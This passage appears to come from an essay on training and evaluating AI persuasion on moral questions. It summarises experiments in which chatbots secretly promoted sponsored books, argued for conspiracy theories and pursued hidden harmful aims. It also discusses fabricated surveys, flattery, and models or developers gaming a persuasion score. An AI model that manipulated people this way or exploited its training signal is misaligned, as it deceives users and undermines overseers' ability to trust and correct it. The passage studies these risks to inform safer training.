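The closest test is a shopping experiment, *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), in which 2,012 people chose an e-book from a catalogue. The researchers had secretly marked a random fifth of the titles as sponsored. People chose a sponsored book 22% of the time with an ordinary search page and 61% of the time with a chatbot told to promote those books. They could then keep their book or take a dollar instead, and roughly a third kept it. After the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, that share fell by about 5 percentage points in the groups that had talked to a persuasive chatbot,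 so about six in seven of those who had kept their book still wanted it.

Most of these choices would pass an endorsement test. But the sponsored books were chosen at random, so the chatbot's success had nothing to do with their quality. People can sincerely endorse a choice that someone steered them towards for no good reason, at least when the stakes are as low as they are in choosing an e-book.

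The conspiracy experiments had the opposite result. After an AI without safeguards had argued for a conspiracy theory, the researchers told participants that it had misled them, and a second AI conversation corrected its false claims. Belief fell by 19.2 points, to about 6 points below where it had started. The correction probably caused much of the drop, so the experiments don't isolate the effect of disclosure. Still, they show that the final rating can reflect the debriefing as much as the original argument. On a moral question, trainers would also have to choose how to describe the persuasion, and people may react differently to "the model told you about a seller's poverty" than to "the model played on your sympathy".

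In other experiments, people were told about the persuasion earlier. Smith and colleagues had 488 people seek advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden aim, such as steering someone towards risky investments. For one group, labels on the chatbot's replies named its tactics and aims, starting after the third reply. That group's beliefs moved 3.3 points towards the chatbot's aim, compared with 15.3 points without labels. The labels came from the chatbot's hidden plans, which a listener would not normally see.

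Disclosure can weaken good arguments as well. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 British adults discuss a policy with a chatbot that was told to persuade them with facts and evidence. Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points without disclosure, and by 13.1 when people saw only a label identifying the chatbot as an AI. When they also read the chatbot's instructions beforehand, it rose by 6.3. The researchers estimated a smaller rise for all 60 policies they tested, so people probably became warier of persuasion whether or not the evidence was good. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) tested a shorter warning about which answer the AI was instructed to argue for.

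If disclosure halved both shifts in the kidney example, from 8 to 4 and from 9 to 4.5, the difference would shrink from −1 to −0.5. The winner would stay the same, but trainers would need four times as many listeners to detect the difference.

### Listeners who disagree

A model can produce a large average shift by strengthening what one part of the audience already thinks. To avoid rewarding this, trainers could score each argument by its effect on whichever camp it moves less. Suppose half the listeners initially support payment and half oppose it. Without the fabricated claim, the argument for A moves supporters 10 points and opponents 6. The argument for B moves supporters only 2 points towards opposing payment, but moves existing opponents 16 points further. The average shifts are still 8 for A and 9 for B, but under the new rule A wins by 6 to 2.

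This rule rewards arguments that persuade people on both sides. In the COVID-19 debates described earlier, sceptics and people with mainstream beliefs improved by about the same amount, which suggests that some factual arguments can do this. But an invented survey may also fool both camps, so the rule doesn't replace a fact check. Nor can it correct a prejudice both camps share. If almost everyone undervalues pigs, an argument that appeals to this prejudice could persuade both supporters and opponents of medical experiments.

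Diverse juries have similar strengths and limits. In 2026 experiments on factual questions, Carro and colleagues found that discussion raised the accuracy of varied panels of seven models from 58% to 64%, but did not improve panels made up of copies of one model. When people voted in groups, with confident answers counting for more, reading a debate raised the accuracy of the vote from 46% to 65%, but discussing the debate afterwards did not raise it further. Adding more AI judges didn't help significantly, so the variety of judges seems to matter more than how many there are.

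A varied jury helps on factual questions because people who make different mistakes can correct one another, but jurors who disagree on a moral question may hold different values. More libertarians would make a jury more likely to approve kidney sales, and more Catholics would make it more likely to reject them. Someone has to choose the mix, and they can't find out whether they chose well by measuring accuracy.

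### Mathematical limits on checking errors

All these rules depend on people or models who make mistakes when they check an argument. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* offers guarantees that allow for such mistakes. A person questions an AI about a claim and checks the details it provides. One failed check means rejection, and the person accepts the claim only after enough checks have passed. The calculation needs two numbers. Let q be the highest chance that a false claim passes a check that the person carries out correctly, and c the lowest chance that the person does carry it out correctly. Then:

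chance that a false claim passes one check ≤ 1 − c × (1 − q)

Suppose each check, done correctly, exposes a false claim half the time, and the person does it correctly 90% of the time. A false claim then passes each check with probability at most 1 − 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55. It takes six checks to bring the chance of accepting a false claim below 5%, since 0.55⁵ is 5.03% and 0.55⁶ is 2.8%.

More checks also make the person more likely to wrongly reject a true claim. If the person does each check correctly 90% of the time, the chance of getting all six right may be only 0.9⁶, or 53%, even if the AI always answers well. The method then can't guarantee more than a 53% chance of accepting a true claim. Improving the person's accuracy helps more than adding checks. At 99% accuracy, five checks would be enough and the guarantee would rise to 95%.

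Weak checks must be repeated many more times. The paper describes a conference schedule with 100 requirements, where a faulty schedule may break only one. Someone who picks requirements at random and judges each correctly 90% of the time needs more than 300 passed checks to keep the risk of accepting a faulty schedule below 5%. Checking every requirement twice would take 200 checks and, if the two checks' errors were independent, would miss a single broken requirement at most 1% of the time.

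The guarantees apply only to claims that are definitely true or false, and the paper excludes "contested judgments". Trainers could use the method to confirm that every statistic in an argument about kidney sales matches its source, which would strengthen the rule against fabrication. But they could not use it to confirm that kidney sales are wrong, because to find q they would need to know how often a check exposes a mistaken moral conclusion, and therefore which conclusions are mistaken.

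Even for factual claims, c has to hold however the AI behaves, including when it gives accurate answers in a form that is hard to check. The paper's simulations used AI models in place of people, so nobody has yet measured how reliably people carry out these checks.

### Monitoring without training

Developers could also measure persuasion without rewarding a model for it, as Hewitt and colleagues recommended for their comparison with deliberative polls. This avoids the main danger, because a model has no incentive to exploit a score that never affects its training.

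An imperfect score can still help when used this way. If an update made a model much more persuasive for A but not for B, reviewers could read the conversations and look for the cause, which might be a fabricated survey, a new habit of flattery or a better argument. A large gap between shifts with and without disclosure would also be worth investigating, though it wouldn't prove manipulation.

Keeping the score out of training takes some discipline, because developers can also select for persuasion indirectly. A developer who trains 20 versions of a model and releases the one with the best persuasion score has selected for persuasion, much like trainers who choose the best of a hundred arguments. Engineers who keep adjusting a model until the warnings stop do the same thing more slowly. Developers who do keep the score out of training still need another way to train the model on moral questions.
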